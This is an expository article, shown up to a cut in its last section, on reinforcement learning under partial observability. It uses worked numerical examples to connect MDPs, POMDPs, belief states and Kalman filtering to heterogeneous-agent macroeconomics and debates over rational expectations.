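# Reinforcement learning with hidden states and long memories, and what it offers agents who see only part of an economy

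## Markov states, hidden states and histories

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make good decisions by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes a situation, acts, receives a numerical reward and then faces a new situation. It tries to collect as much reward as possible over time without being told which actions are right. The field draws on research into animal learning, early game-playing programs, and the mathematics of control that Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. Economists use the same mathematics to describe how households decide how much to save and firms decide when to invest.

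Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that the agent sees everything about the present that affects the future. Backgammon meets this condition because only the board position and the dice roll matter, regardless of how the pieces got there. A household in an economy sees wages, prices and an interest rate, but much of what drives them is hidden from it, such as the distribution of wealth and other households' plans.

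### Decisions when the state is visible

The two-regime example, a small invented economy, illustrates the definitions. The economy is either strong or weak, and it keeps its regime from one quarter to the next with probability 0.9. Each quarter an agent invests or holds. Investing pays +1 in a strong quarter and −2 in a weak one, and holding pays 0. The agent is too small for its choice to affect the regime. In the first version of the example, a statistical office announces the regime at the start of every quarter.

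A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward k steps away is worth γᵏ times as much as the same reward today. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each state. The value function of a policy gives the expected discounted sum of rewards starting from each state.

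The values under the best possible policy satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over all next states s′. The equation replaces an infinite stream of future rewards with a single step: today's reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands tomorrow. With γ = 0.95, and with the agent investing only in strong quarters, the two-regime example gives

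V(strong) = 1 + 0.95 × [0.9 V(strong) + 0.1 V(weak)]

V(weak) = 0 + 0.95 × [0.1 V(strong) + 0.9 V(weak)]

and the solution is V(strong) ≈ 12.08 and V(weak) ≈ 7.92. A weak quarter is worth nearly 8 although the agent earns nothing in it, because strong quarters will come back. In larger problems one can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side of the equation again and again. Each pass shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, so at 0.95 about fourteen passes halve it.

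The action value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from taking action a in state s and choosing optimally afterwards. In the example, Q(strong, invest) is 12.08 and Q(strong, hold) is 11.08, while Q(weak, hold) is 7.92 and Q(weak, invest) is 5.92. The gaps of 1 and 2 equal the differences in immediate payoff, because the choice does not affect later quarters. An agent that has the action values can decide without a model of the economy by picking the action with the largest value in the current state. With V alone, it would also need to know the transition probabilities and rewards.

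### Learning from experience

An agent that does not know the probabilities or the rewards has to estimate values from what happens to it. Many of the field's learning rules share one form:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (target − old estimate)

If the target is the latest observation and the step size is 1/n at the nth observation, the rule computes an ordinary average. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, is another case. Its target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best-looking action in the next state:

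Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here η is the step size. Suppose η is 0.1 and the current estimate for investing in a strong quarter is 10, the largest entry for that regime. The agent invests, earns 1, and the next quarter is strong again. The target is 1 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.5, so the estimate moves to 10.05. The rule uses one sampled next state, whereas the Bellman equation sums over all of them, but averaging over many visits approximates that sum. As Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, the estimates converge to the true action values if the agent keeps them in a table, visits every pair of state and action infinitely often, and lowers the step size at a suitable rate. The averaging also requires that the next states after "strong, invest" have the same probabilities whatever happened before the strong quarter. Otherwise, the table averages over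 unlike cases.

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly, without a table of values. The policy has parameters θ and chooses its actions with some randomness. The agent plays out an episode, records the discounted reward Gₖ that it collected from each step k onward, and changes θ by η Σ γᵏ⁻¹ Gₖ ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ), which makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. The agent needs no model of the environment, because the probability of an episode is a product of the environment's probabilities and the policy's, and only the policy's depend on θ. However, the gradient estimates are noisy, and the method is guaranteed to reach only a local optimum. The argument also holds in non-Markov environments. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, derive such a gradient for an agent that keeps a compact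 summary of its past, and they train the summary and the choice of action together.

### The Markov property, and a rate that lacks it

A process has the Markov property when its present value tells as much about its future as its whole past does. For states and actions, *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes the condition as

P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ)

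The regime satisfies the Markov property because a strong quarter leads to another with probability 0.9, whether the boom is one quarter old or ten. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says informally that the present state must hold enough information to predict the future. Whether it does depends on which variable we call the state, and the same economy can contain some variables that meet this requirement and others that don't.

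If the statistical office closes, the agent no longer learns the regime and sees only the interest rate, which is high with probability 0.8 in a strong quarter and 0.2 in a weak one. In the long run, out of every 1,000 quarters, about 322 have a high rate following a high one, and about 178 have a high rate following a low one. The next quarter's rate is also high in about 226 of the 322 cases and about 96 of the 178. So the chance of a high rate next quarter is about 0.70 after high-high and about 0.54 after low-high, even though the current rate is high in both cases. A high rate after a low one may well be a fluke in a weak quarter. Two high rates in a row are stronger evidence of a strong economy, and strong economies tend to last.

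Adding last quarter's rate to the state does not make it Markov. After two high rates in a row, the chance that the next rate is high is about 0.72 if the rate before those two was also high, and about 0.66 if it was low.

The difference affects the decision as well as the forecast. On average, investing when the rate is high earns about 0.76 if the previous rate was also high, but loses about 0.25 if the previous rate was low. A policy based only on today's rate has to treat both cases the same.

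### Hidden states

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the state and instead receives observations that depend on it. Karl Johan Åström described the framework in 1965. Formally, a POMDP is a tuple of eight items.

| Item | Meaning | Two-regime example |
|---|---|---|
| S | hidden states | strong, weak |
| A | actions | invest, hold |
| O | observations | high rate, low rate |
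| P | probability of each next state, given state and action | same regime 0.9, other regime 0.1, for either action |
| Z | probability of each observation, given the state | high rate: 0.8 if strong, 0.2 if weak |
| r | reward, given state and action | invest: +1 if strong, −2 if weak; hold: 0 |
| γ | discount factor | 0.95 |
| b₀ | probabilities of the starting state | 0.5 each |

If each observation reveals the state exactly, the POMDP is an ordinary MDP. Otherwise, the agent may gain from using its history, hₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), the list of its observations and actions so far. A policy then maps histories to actions. The exact theory condenses the history into a belief state, which gives the probability of each hidden state.

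Authors differ on whether rewards belong in the history. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) leaves them out, and *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* includes them. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) points out that the standard model lets actions depend only on past observations and actions, whereas research on learning in POMDPs tacitly counts rewards among the observations. The choice matters a good deal in the two-regime example, because an agent that saw its payoff after investing would know last quarter's regime for certain, and investing would become a way to get information. The agent in the example therefore chooses without seeing past payoffs, as it would if the investment's returns arrived years later. A learning algorithm may still use payoffs during training to correct its estimates, but the rule it produces uses only rates and past actions.

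### Processes that depend on the whole past

A POMDP explains dependence on the past by a hidden state, but a more general definition needs no hidden state. In the non-Markovian decision process of Kar and colleagues, the next observation is drawn from a distribution pₜ(· | o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ), and the reward is also a function of all observations and actions to date. Their example is a chatbot, which cannot interpret a user's "yes" without the conversation before it. Summing over the hidden states turns any POMDP into a process of this kind. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a similar definition, in which the environment is any function from a history and an action to probabilities for the next observation and reward. At that level of generality, no summary simpler than the history is sufficient.

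The Markov property holds trivially if the state is the entire history, which is why Murphy can remark that the Markov assumption loses no generality. But using the entire history is very impractical. Forty quarters of rates that are either high or low allow more than a trillion different sequences. Worse, a history keeps growing, so an agent living through one long run never meets the same state twice, and the condition that Q-learning visit every entry infinitely often fails. Any workable method has to discard part of the past, and choosing which part is difficult.

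### Unknown, hidden or changing

An agent may not know the dynamics, may not see the state, or may face dynamics that change, and these three difficulties are easy to confuse.

In the first case, unknown dynamics, the statistical office still announces the regime, but the agent does not know the 0.9 or the payoffs. The agent has a proper Markov state and can learn the missing numbers from experience. After 100 quarters its estimate of the 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.03, and after 10,000 quarters about 0.003. The drawback is that the agent has to explore, trying actions that look poor to find out whether they are.

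An agent that knows every number in the table above still cannot be sure which regime it is in, because the state is hidden. More data of the same kind will not remove the uncertainty, since even an endless run of high rates raises the probability of a strong quarter only to about 0.96. The agent can improve its estimate by remembering recent observations.

When the dynamics change, a learner should give old data less weight. Suppose the central bank changes its policy so that strong quarters bring a high rate 50 percent of the time instead of 80 percent. The old data are now misleading, but a learner with step size 1/n gives them the same weight as new data. A learner with a constant step size of 0.1 gives an observation from twenty quarters ago about 12 percent of the weight of the latest one, so its estimates adapt to the change but never quite settle.

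These boundaries are less firm than they look. Unknown dynamics can be written as a hidden state that never changes, and Murphy classes problems with an unseen fixed parameter as a special kind of POMDP. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats partial observability as conceptually quite different from uncertainty about which of several related environments the agent is in, but notes that in both cases the agent may benefit from using its whole history.

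The distinction between hidden states and changing dynamics is the one most likely to cause trouble in practice. In the two-regime example, every number in the table stays fixed, but stretches in which high rates are common, ten quarters long on average, alternate with stretches in which they are rare. An observer who does not know about the regimes could easily conclude that the economy's dynamics keep changing. A learner that forgets will relearn each regime from scratch, whereas one that remembers can often recognise a returning boom after two or three high rates. If the central bank adopts a new kind of policy, the learner that forgets has the advantage, because no stretch of the past resembles the new policy. A household can face hidden states and changing dynamics at once, because it cannot see the distribution of wealth and the behaviour of prices may shift as other households revise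 their plans.

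## Why prices are not a Markov state

The two-regime example had one hidden variable with two values. In the models economists use to study saving and inequality, the hidden variable is the whole distribution of wealth and income across households, and the interest rates and wages households see depend on it.

### An economy of many households

A heterogeneous-agent model describes an economy with many households that differ in wealth and income. *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard version. A household has wealth b and income yz. The factor y is specific to the household and follows its own Markov process, and the household cannot insure against changes in it. The factor z is an economy-wide shock, such as a recession, that affects everyone's income. The household chooses consumption c to maximise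 its expected discounted utility, and it enters the next period with wealth (1 + r)b + yz − c, where r is the interest rate. It can borrow only up to a fixed limit. Households that start out identical come to differ in income and wealth because they experience different shocks to y.

Prices have to clear markets. In Mark Huggett's 1993 economy, households lend only to one another, so the interest rate r settles where their savings add up to zero. In Per Krusell and Anthony Smith's 1998 economy, households own the capital that firms use, and r equals the extra output from one more unit of capital, minus depreciation. Firms also pay a wage. In both economies each household is a price-taker, too small for its own saving to move any price.

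The cross-sectional distribution records how households are spread over wealth and income at one date. If we divide wealth and income into N cells, the distribution becomes a histogram g, a list of N numbers giving the share of households in each cell. Three equations then describe how the economy moves:

pₜ = P*(gₜ, zₜ)

gₜ₊₁ = Aᵀ gₜ

zₜ₊₁ ~ T(· | zₜ)

The first equation gives market-clearing prices p as a function of the distribution and the shock. In the second, A is a table of N rows and N columns whose entry in row j and column k is the probability that a household in cell j moves to cell k. The household's saving rule and income risk determine this probability. Multiplying by the transpose Aᵀ adds up the flows into each cell. This step involves no chance, because with so many households a 10 percent probability of moving becomes a flow of exactly 10 percent. The third equation describes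 the next shock, which is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current shock.

Suppose each household's saving depends only on its own cell, current prices and the shock. Then gₜ and zₜ determine prices, prices and zₜ determine A, and A and gₜ determine gₜ₊₁. The probabilities for zₜ₊₁ depend only on zₜ, so the pair (g, z) has the Markov property. Tomorrow's prices are P*(gₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₁), so their probabilities depend on gₜ and zₜ, but today's prices reveal only a little about gₜ.

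A function of a Markov process can itself be Markov, so the equations do not quite prove that prices lack the Markov property. A small example completes the proof. In it, z stays at 1 and all households earn the same wage. Each household carries into next year 1 unit, plus 90 percent of its wealth up to 10, plus 98 percent of any wealth above 10. In economy A every household holds 10. In economy B half of them hold nothing and the other half hold 20. Average capital is 10 in both, so if output is the cube root of capital and 3 percent of capital wears out each year, the interest rate is 4.18 percent in both. A year later, average capital is still 10 in A, and the interest rate is still 4.18 percent. In B the poor hold 1 and the rich 19.8, so average capital rises to 10.4 and the interest rate falls to 4.00 percent. The rates differ in the second year because the two economies began with different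 distributions of wealth, which no household sees.

### The Master equation

Economists usually give households rational expectations, the assumption that their forecasts use the true probabilities implied by the model they live in. A household in economy A or B cannot then write its Bellman equation with the interest rate as the state, because the rate does not determine the probabilities of what comes next. It needs the distribution and the shock. Writing s for the household's own wealth and income, the equation is

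V(s, g, z) = max over c of { u(c) + γ E[ V(s′, g′, z′) | s, g, z ] }

with prices from P*(g, z) and g′ = Aᵀg. Economists call it the Master equation, a name they took from the mathematics of mean field games, which are games with so many players that each responds only to the distribution of the others.

The equation is hard to solve because V depends on the distribution g. Benjamin Moll's *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2024) uses a histogram of 100,000 cells as its example. Even if each cell could take only two values, a table of V would need 2 to the power of 100,000 entries for each s and z, a number with more than 30,000 digits. Moving one histogram forward by one period takes far less computation, a single multiplication by a table that is mostly zeros. Moll stresses that the difficulty arises only when the distribution enters the household's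 expectations, because V then needs a value for every distribution that might arise. The household also has to know everyone else's saving rule, which A contains and which comes from solving the same equation.

Researchers have made progress on the Master equation by using neural networks to approximate V without a table. But Moll considers the equation still extremely hard to solve, and often prohibitively so.

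### Moll's case against forecasting the distribution

Moll uses this difficulty to argue against assuming rational expectations about prices. He starts from the fact that households in these models care only about prices, because by construction the distribution appears in neither their utility nor their budget. For this argument, he counts variables such as the chance of finding a job as prices too.

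He then argues that a household with rational expectations has to forecast prices by forecasting the distribution, because the distribution determines them. A person deciding whether to take out a mortgage would have to predict who will hold which assets across the whole economy, or even the whole world. This step is the most open to challenge, because it assumes that a correct price forecast requires forecasting the distribution. A shorter summary, or a long enough record of prices, might do as well.

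Moll's next premise, which he calls self-evident, is that nobody forecasts this way. He adds that if the best numerical methods struggle with the Master equation, real households can hardly be solving it. Oskar Morgenstern had already objected in 1935 that perfect foresight would require a person to know how everyone else's actions affect prices. A defender can reply that households don't need to solve the equation if their forecasts are roughly right, much as a cyclist balances without knowing mechanics. But cyclists learn to balance by trial and error, so the defence must also explain how households learn good forecasts, and what they can learn depends on what they observe.

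If households forecast prices directly, as Moll proposes, they face a POMDP. The hidden state is the pair (g, z), and the observations are prices and the household's own wealth and income. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) applies the same description to any household that sees prices or summary statistics instead of the full distribution. This POMDP is special because a price-taker's choices change its own wealth but not the hidden state, so the household can't learn anything new about the economy by saving more or less this year.

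### Average capital as a substitute

Krusell and Smith found a way around the distribution in 1998. In their method, households assume that average capital K follows a simple rule,

log K′ = m(z) + n(z) log K

with one pair of coefficients for each value of the shock. The researcher guesses the coefficients and solves the household's problem with K in place of g. The next step is to simulate the economy with its full distribution, and then to fit the rule to the simulated data by least squares. If the fitted coefficients differ from the guess, the researcher adjusts the guess and repeats the procedure until the two agree.

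*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives an R² above 0.9999, so the rule accounts for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in next period's capital. Young (2005), in *Approximate Aggregation*, traces this fit to two features of the model. Prices are known functions of average capital, and average capital evolves almost independently of the rest of the distribution. The second feature requires households to save nearly the same share of an extra unit of wealth. If households kept 91 percent of wealth above 10 instead of 98 percent, average capital in economy B would rise only to 10.05, and next year's interest rates in economies A and B would still differ, at 4.18 and 4.16 percent. If all households saved the same share of extra wealth, the two rates would be identical.

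In the Krusell-Smith economy, a household that knows total labour can work out average capital K and productivity z from current prices. Output is zK^α L^(1−α), where L is total labour and α is capital's share of income, so the wage divided by the interest rate before depreciation equals (1 − α)K/(αL). In economy A the wage is 1.436 and the rate before depreciation is 0.0718, a ratio of 20. When α is one third and L is 1, this ratio equals 2K, so K is 10, and the household can then find z from either price. Krusell and Smith's households use K and z to forecast, so current prices are very nearly a Markov state. *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games* (Wibault, Forkel and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes a version of this economy as nearly fully observable.

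A rule for forecasting aggregate capital can have an R² of 0.9999 and still be inaccurate. In *Assessing the accuracy of the aggregate law of motion*, Den Haan (2010) used data from a Krusell-Smith economy to construct rules that are clearly wrong but fit well. The true standard deviation of capital could be up to 14 percent higher than the rule implied when the R² was 0.9999, and up to 119 percent higher when it was 0.99. The R² measures forecasts one period ahead, and each forecast starts from the true capital stock, so errors never accumulate. Capital also moves slowly. If its correlation from one quarter to the next is 0.995, forecasting no change gives an R² of 0.99. A harder test is to run the rule forward on its own forecasts without correcting them.

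In other economies, mean wealth doesn't help forecast prices at all. The clearest case is Huggett's economy, where mean wealth is always zero because one household's bond is another's debt. Moll points out that if labour supply depends on wealth, even today's wage depends on the whole wealth distribution. Gordon (2011), in *Computing Dynamic Heterogeneous-Agent Economies*, solved an extreme version of an overlapping-generations economy, in which households of different ages live side by side. No small set of variables forecast prices accurately in that version, so he had to use the distribution itself as a state variable.

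Moll also objects to Krusell and Smith's shortcut because he knows of no evidence that people forecast average wealth in order to forecast interest rates. He is more sympathetic to a variant in which households apply the same kind of rule to prices themselves. The Krusell-Smith result limits Moll's argument in one well-studied economy, where a household loses very little by not seeing the distribution, but it does not show that households can ignore the distribution in general.

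### What a long record of prices reveals

In economies A and B, last year's interest rate gives the household what this year's rate alone cannot. The two rates reveal average capital in both years, and from these it can calculate next year's:

Kₜ₊₁ = 1 + 0.9Kₜ + 0.98(Kₜ − 1 − 0.9Kₜ₋₁)

The term in brackets measures how much extra the rich saved last year. In B, capital of 10 followed by 10.4 gives 10.752, which is exactly right. Two years of capital are enough here only because the saving rule has a single kink and nothing random happens. Saving rules usually have many kinks, and income shocks keep moving households across them.

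Yang and colleagues make a general version of this point. They assume that households see the entire history of prices but never the distribution, and they argue that this alone does not depart from rational expectations. They appeal to a theorem by the statistician Herman Wold, which covers processes whose means, variances and covariances stay the same over time. Leaving aside any part that is perfectly predictable, one can write such a process as

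pₜ = εₜ + κ₁εₜ₋₁ + κ₂εₜ₋₂ + …

where each ε is the error of the best linear forecast from past prices. They add the condition of invertibility, under which one can work back from prices to the shocks behind them. An infinite price history is then enough to forecast the next price.

The theorem proves less than this, because it does not guarantee that the forecast errors ε are the economy's true shocks. Suppose a shock e with variance 1 moves a price by one unit this quarter and by two units next quarter, so that pₜ = eₜ + 2eₜ₋₁. A household that knew the shocks would forecast next quarter's price with an error variance of 1. Wold's version of the same process is pₜ = εₜ + 0.5εₜ₋₁, where ε has variance 4. Both versions give the price a variance of 5 and a covariance of 2 between neighbouring quarters. If the shocks are normally distributed, a household that sees only prices cannot tell the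 two versions apart, however long its record, and its forecasts have an error variance of 4. News that arrives before most of its effect, such as the announcement of a future tax change, can produce this pattern. Assuming invertibility rules out such cases, but Yang and colleagues do not prove that their economies satisfy it. Wold's theorem also concerns linear forecasts, while Moll wants these models for financial crises, where linear approximations fail.

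A more direct argument starts from the law of motion for the distribution, which contains no randomness. Given the starting distribution and everyone's saving rule, the path of z fixes the whole path of g. A household that remembered every economy-wide shock could in principle calculate the histogram. If the economy is ergodic, the influence of its starting point fades and a limited history comes close. Azinovic-Yang and Žemlička (2025), in *Deep Learning in the Sequence Space*, build a solution method on this idea and illustrate it with a simple economy in which all capital wears out each period:

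log Kₜ = constant + log(productivityₜ₋₁) + α log Kₜ₋₁

Capital from T periods ago affects today's log capital with weight α^T. If α is one third, a 10 percent difference in capital shrinks to about 0.04 percent after five periods.

Persistent shocks make the necessary history much longer. If productivity keeps 99 percent of its deviation from one quarter to the next, the effect of an old deviation takes about 460 quarters to fall to 1 percent of its original size. Even so, Azinovic-Yang and Žemlička suggest that a few hundred quarterly shocks can replace tens of thousands of histogram cells in some models. An economy with crises could be harder to summarize this way. Moll's prototype has two stable conditions, good and bad, and switches between them only occasionally, so a record of shocks would have to reach back to the last switch. The household might be able to tell which condition the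 economy is in from the level of prices.

The argument about shocks applies to households only if they can observe or infer the shocks. In the Krusell-Smith economy, households can infer the shocks from the wage and the interest rate. Yang and colleagues let households in their Huggett economy observe z directly, so a household with a long memory would not need Wold's theorem. When several kinds of shock move a single price, households may be unable to tell them apart.

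To calculate the distribution from past shocks, a household would also need to know everyone's saving rule, which is the kind of knowledge Moll finds implausible. But it could skip the calculation and learn from experience which price histories tend to precede which prices. Moll's claim that good price forecasts must go through the distribution is therefore too strong. His description of the household's problem as a POMDP still holds, because an agent in a POMDP has to rely on the history when its current observation is not enough.

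When households act on past prices, (g, z) is no longer a Markov state, because households in two economies with the same distribution g and the same shock z can save differently if their pasts differ. In general, the state would have to include the distribution of households over all possible personal histories, and the number of histories grows exponentially with time. Wibault and colleagues avoid this by assuming that all households see the same prices and that a household's private past gives no further information about the economy once its current wealth and income are known. The state then only needs to add the shared price history to (g, z).

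## Belief states

An agent that knows the probabilities in its POMDP can compress its history into a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given that history. This compression loses nothing that matters for the agent's decisions.

### Updating a belief

Suppose the agent holds belief b, takes action a and then observes o. It first works out how likely each state has become before the observation arrives:

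b̄(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum runs over all states s the agent might have been in. The agent then applies Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′) b̄(s′) / Σ Z(o | s″) b̄(s″)

Each state's probability rises or falls according to how likely the observation is in that state. The denominator is the total probability of observing o, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The observation depends only on the new state, so the past enters the calculation only through b̄.

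In the two-regime example, the belief state is a single number, b, the probability that the economy is strong. It starts at 0.5. If the first rate is high, b becomes 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. The regime may change by the next quarter, so the agent's prediction for that quarter falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A second high rate raises b to 0.592 / 0.644, or about 0.92. If the first rate is low instead, b falls to 0.2 and the prediction for the next quarter is 0.26. A high rate then raises b to only 0.208 / 0.356, or about 0.58.

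Investing earns b − 2(1 − b) = 3b − 2 on average, so it pays only when b is above 2/3.

| Rates so far | Belief that the economy is strong | Average payoff from investing |
|---|---|---|
| high | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| high, high | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| low, high | 0.58 | −0.25 |
| high, low | 0.42 | −0.75 |

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, argue that an agent has to take its own degree of uncertainty into account, so they reject acting as if the most probable state were the true one. In the table, for example, a strong economy is the most probable state at both 0.92 and 0.58, but investing at 0.58 loses money.

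### Decisions over beliefs

The belief has the Markov property even though the interest rate does not. Given b and an action, the agent can calculate the probability of each possible next observation and the belief that would follow it, and nothing else in the history changes these numbers. At a belief of 0.8, for example, a high rate next has probability 0.644 and would move the belief to 0.92, while a low rate has probability 0.356 and would move it to 0.42.

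A POMDP therefore turns into an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs, called the belief MDP. Its Bellman equation is

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σ b(s) r(s, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

where the first sum runs over hidden states, the second over observations, and b′ is the belief after observation o. The reward term may look odd, since the agent seems to collect a reward for merely believing that the economy is strong. Kaelbling and colleagues answer that a belief computed from the correct model matches the true frequency of each state, so the average reward is real.

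The new MDP has infinitely many states, because b can take any value between 0 and 1. Its value function nevertheless has a simple shape when the agent plans for a fixed number of quarters. With one quarter left, investing is worth 1 in a strong economy and −2 in a weak one, which we can write as the vector (1, −2). The vector for holding is (0, 0). The value of an action at belief b is the average of its two entries, weighted by b and 1 − b, so a graph of it is a straight line. The agent takes the better action:

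V₁(b) = max(3b − 2, 0)

This function is flat up to 2/3 and then rises with slope 3.

With two quarters left, a plan consists of an action now and an action for each rate that may appear next quarter. There are eight such plans, and each again has one value if the economy is strong today and another if it is weak. Only four plans are best at some belief:

| Plan | Value if strong | Value if weak | Best when b is |
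|---|---|---|---|
| Hold, then hold | 0 | 0 | below 0.29 |
| Hold, then invest only if the rate is high | 0.646 | −0.266 | 0.29 to 0.67 |
| Invest, then invest only if the rate is high | 1.646 | −2.266 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Invest, then invest | 1.665 | −3.615 | above 0.99 |

The same reasoning holds for any number of quarters. Every plan has a vector, every vector gives a straight line, and the value function is the upper edge of all the lines. With more than two hidden states, the lines become planes. The value function is always piecewise linear, meaning it consists of straight pieces, and convex, meaning it never bulges upwards between two points.

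Convexity reflects what an agent loses by not knowing the regime. With one quarter left, an agent that knows the regime earns 1 in a strong economy and 0 in a weak one. An agent at b = 0.5 earns 0, which is 0.5 less than the informed agent's average.

The number of plans grows very quickly, from 8 for two quarters in this small example to 128 for three, 32,768 for four and more than two billion for five. If an algorithm discards plans that are never best before it builds longer ones, 32 candidates remain for three quarters. The witness algorithm of Kaelbling and colleagues goes further. It searches for a belief at which some missing plan would do better than those already found, and stops when none exists.

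If the agent plans over an infinite horizon with discounting, the value function stays convex but may have infinitely many linear pieces. A finite plan can still get arbitrarily close to the optimal value if it is long enough. In the example, no policy earns more than 1 per quarter on average, so at a discount factor of 0.95 all earnings after the first 150 quarters are together worth less than 0.01 today.

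### Acting to gain information

In the two-regime example, the agent's choice affects neither the regime nor what the agent sees, so the best policy considers only the current quarter's payoff and invests when b exceeds 2/3. In many other problems, an agent can give up some reward to learn more before committing.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with the tiger problem. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the door with the reward earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point and correctly indicates where the tiger is 85 percent of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door and the problem starts again.

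Opening a door at random loses 45 on average. After one sound from the left, the agent's belief that the tiger is there is 0.85, and opening the right-hand door would still lose 6.5 on average. After two sounds from the same side, the belief is 0.97, and opening the opposite door earns 6.7 on average. The best policy is to listen until the agent has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other. This takes about 2.7 rounds of listening on average, so the agent nets about 4 per tiger. Listening never moves the tiger and always reduces the reward, so it helps only by improving the decision that follows.

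Less accurate hearing makes it worth waiting longer before opening. When Kaelbling and colleagues lower the accuracy to 65 percent, the best policy is to wait for a lead of five. Opening at a lead of four would already earn about 1.5 on average, but listening further is worth more.

If the agent in the two-regime example saw its payoffs immediately, investing would also reveal the regime. With two quarters left, the agent should invest whenever b is above 0.63. At b = 0.65 it expects to lose 0.05 this quarter, but knowing the regime adds about 0.11 to the discounted value of the next one. The Bellman equation for beliefs accounts for both effects because V(b′) already includes the value of information. A price-taking household gets no such benefit from its saving, so it could gain only by paying for information directly, for example by buying a forecast.

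### Uncertainty about the state and about the model

The update treats the probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 as known, so a belief of 0.58 reflects uncertainty about the regime but not about those probabilities.

Errors in the probabilities used to compute a belief can lead to bad decisions, and the belief itself gives no sign of them. Suppose an agent wrongly thinks the rate is high 95 percent of the time in a strong economy and 5 percent of the time in a weak one. After a low rate and then a high one, it calculates a belief of 0.76 and invests, expecting to earn 0.27. Its true average payoff is −0.25. It will make the same mistake whenever a high rate follows a low one in this way, even if it applies Bayes' rule correctly.

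An agent that is unsure of its model can treat the model as part of the hidden state. With two regimes and two candidate models, the hidden state has four possible values, and the agent updates the probability of each. Whether it can learn the right model this way depends on the observations.

This approach requires a prior probability for each model, but multi-environment POMDPs do not. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, describe a multi-environment POMDP as a list of POMDPs that share states, actions and observations, and judge a policy by its result in the POMDP where it does worst.

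Averaging over models and guarding against the worst case can lead to opposite actions. Suppose that in model A a high rate signals a strong economy, as before, and that in model B it signals a weak one with the same reliability. After two high rates, investing earns 0.76 on average under A and −1.76 under B. An agent that gives A a probability of 0.9 expects to earn 0.51 and invests, while one that guards against the worst case holds. Seeing more rates will not show which model is right, because both produce identical patterns of rates.

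### The Kalman filter and signal extraction

If the hidden state is a quantity, such as the underlying rate of inflation, the belief is a whole curve of probabilities. Usually the agent cannot store such a curve exactly, but there is one important exception. Suppose the hidden quantity x and the observation y follow

x′ = ax + w

y = x + e

where the disturbances w and e are normally distributed with variances W and R. If the agent starts with a normally distributed belief, its belief stays normal for ever, so a mean m and a variance v describe it completely. The update, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, is

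K = v / (v + R)

m ← m + K(y − m)

v ← (1 − K)v

K is the Kalman gain, the share of a surprise that the agent treats as news about x. To prepare for the next period, the agent multiplies m by a and replaces v with a²v + W.

Suppose a household thinks underlying inflation is 2 percent, with variance 1, and then sees measured inflation of 5 percent. If the measurement noise has variance 2, the gain is 1/3. The household raises its estimate by a third of the 3-point surprise, to 3 percent, and its variance falls to 2/3. If underlying inflation x follows a random walk (a = 1) whose shocks have variance W = 1/3, the variance returns to 1 before the next observation, and the gain stays at 1/3 in every period. The household is then following adaptive expectations, in which people revise their forecast by a fixed share of their last error. Economists had used that rule as a plausible description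 of behaviour, and around 1960 John Muth showed the conditions under which it is also optimal.

The variance of a Kalman filter's belief does not depend on the data, so it is the same after a surprising observation as after an expected one. A belief about regimes can become much less certain after a single surprise. In the two-regime example, a low rate after two high ones takes the belief from 0.92 to 0.56, which is close to complete uncertainty. The regime version is more natural for an economy that can fall into a crisis.

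Economists call this kind of inference signal extraction, and Robert Lucas made it central to macroeconomics in 1972. Townsend (2025) describes his model in *Information frictions in macroeconomics*. Young workers sell goods for money, which they spend when they are old. People trade on two islands, and nobody on one island can see the other. The money supply grows by a random amount, and a random share of the young goes to each island. A high price on an island may therefore come from more money everywhere or from few young sellers on that island. Extra work is worthwhile only in the second case, but sellers see only the price and have to estimate how much of it is due to each cause.

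Lucas, in *Some International Evidence on Output-Inflation Tradeoffs*, used a linear version the following year. A seller's estimate of the general price level is

(1 − θ) × local price + θ × price level expected beforehand, with θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

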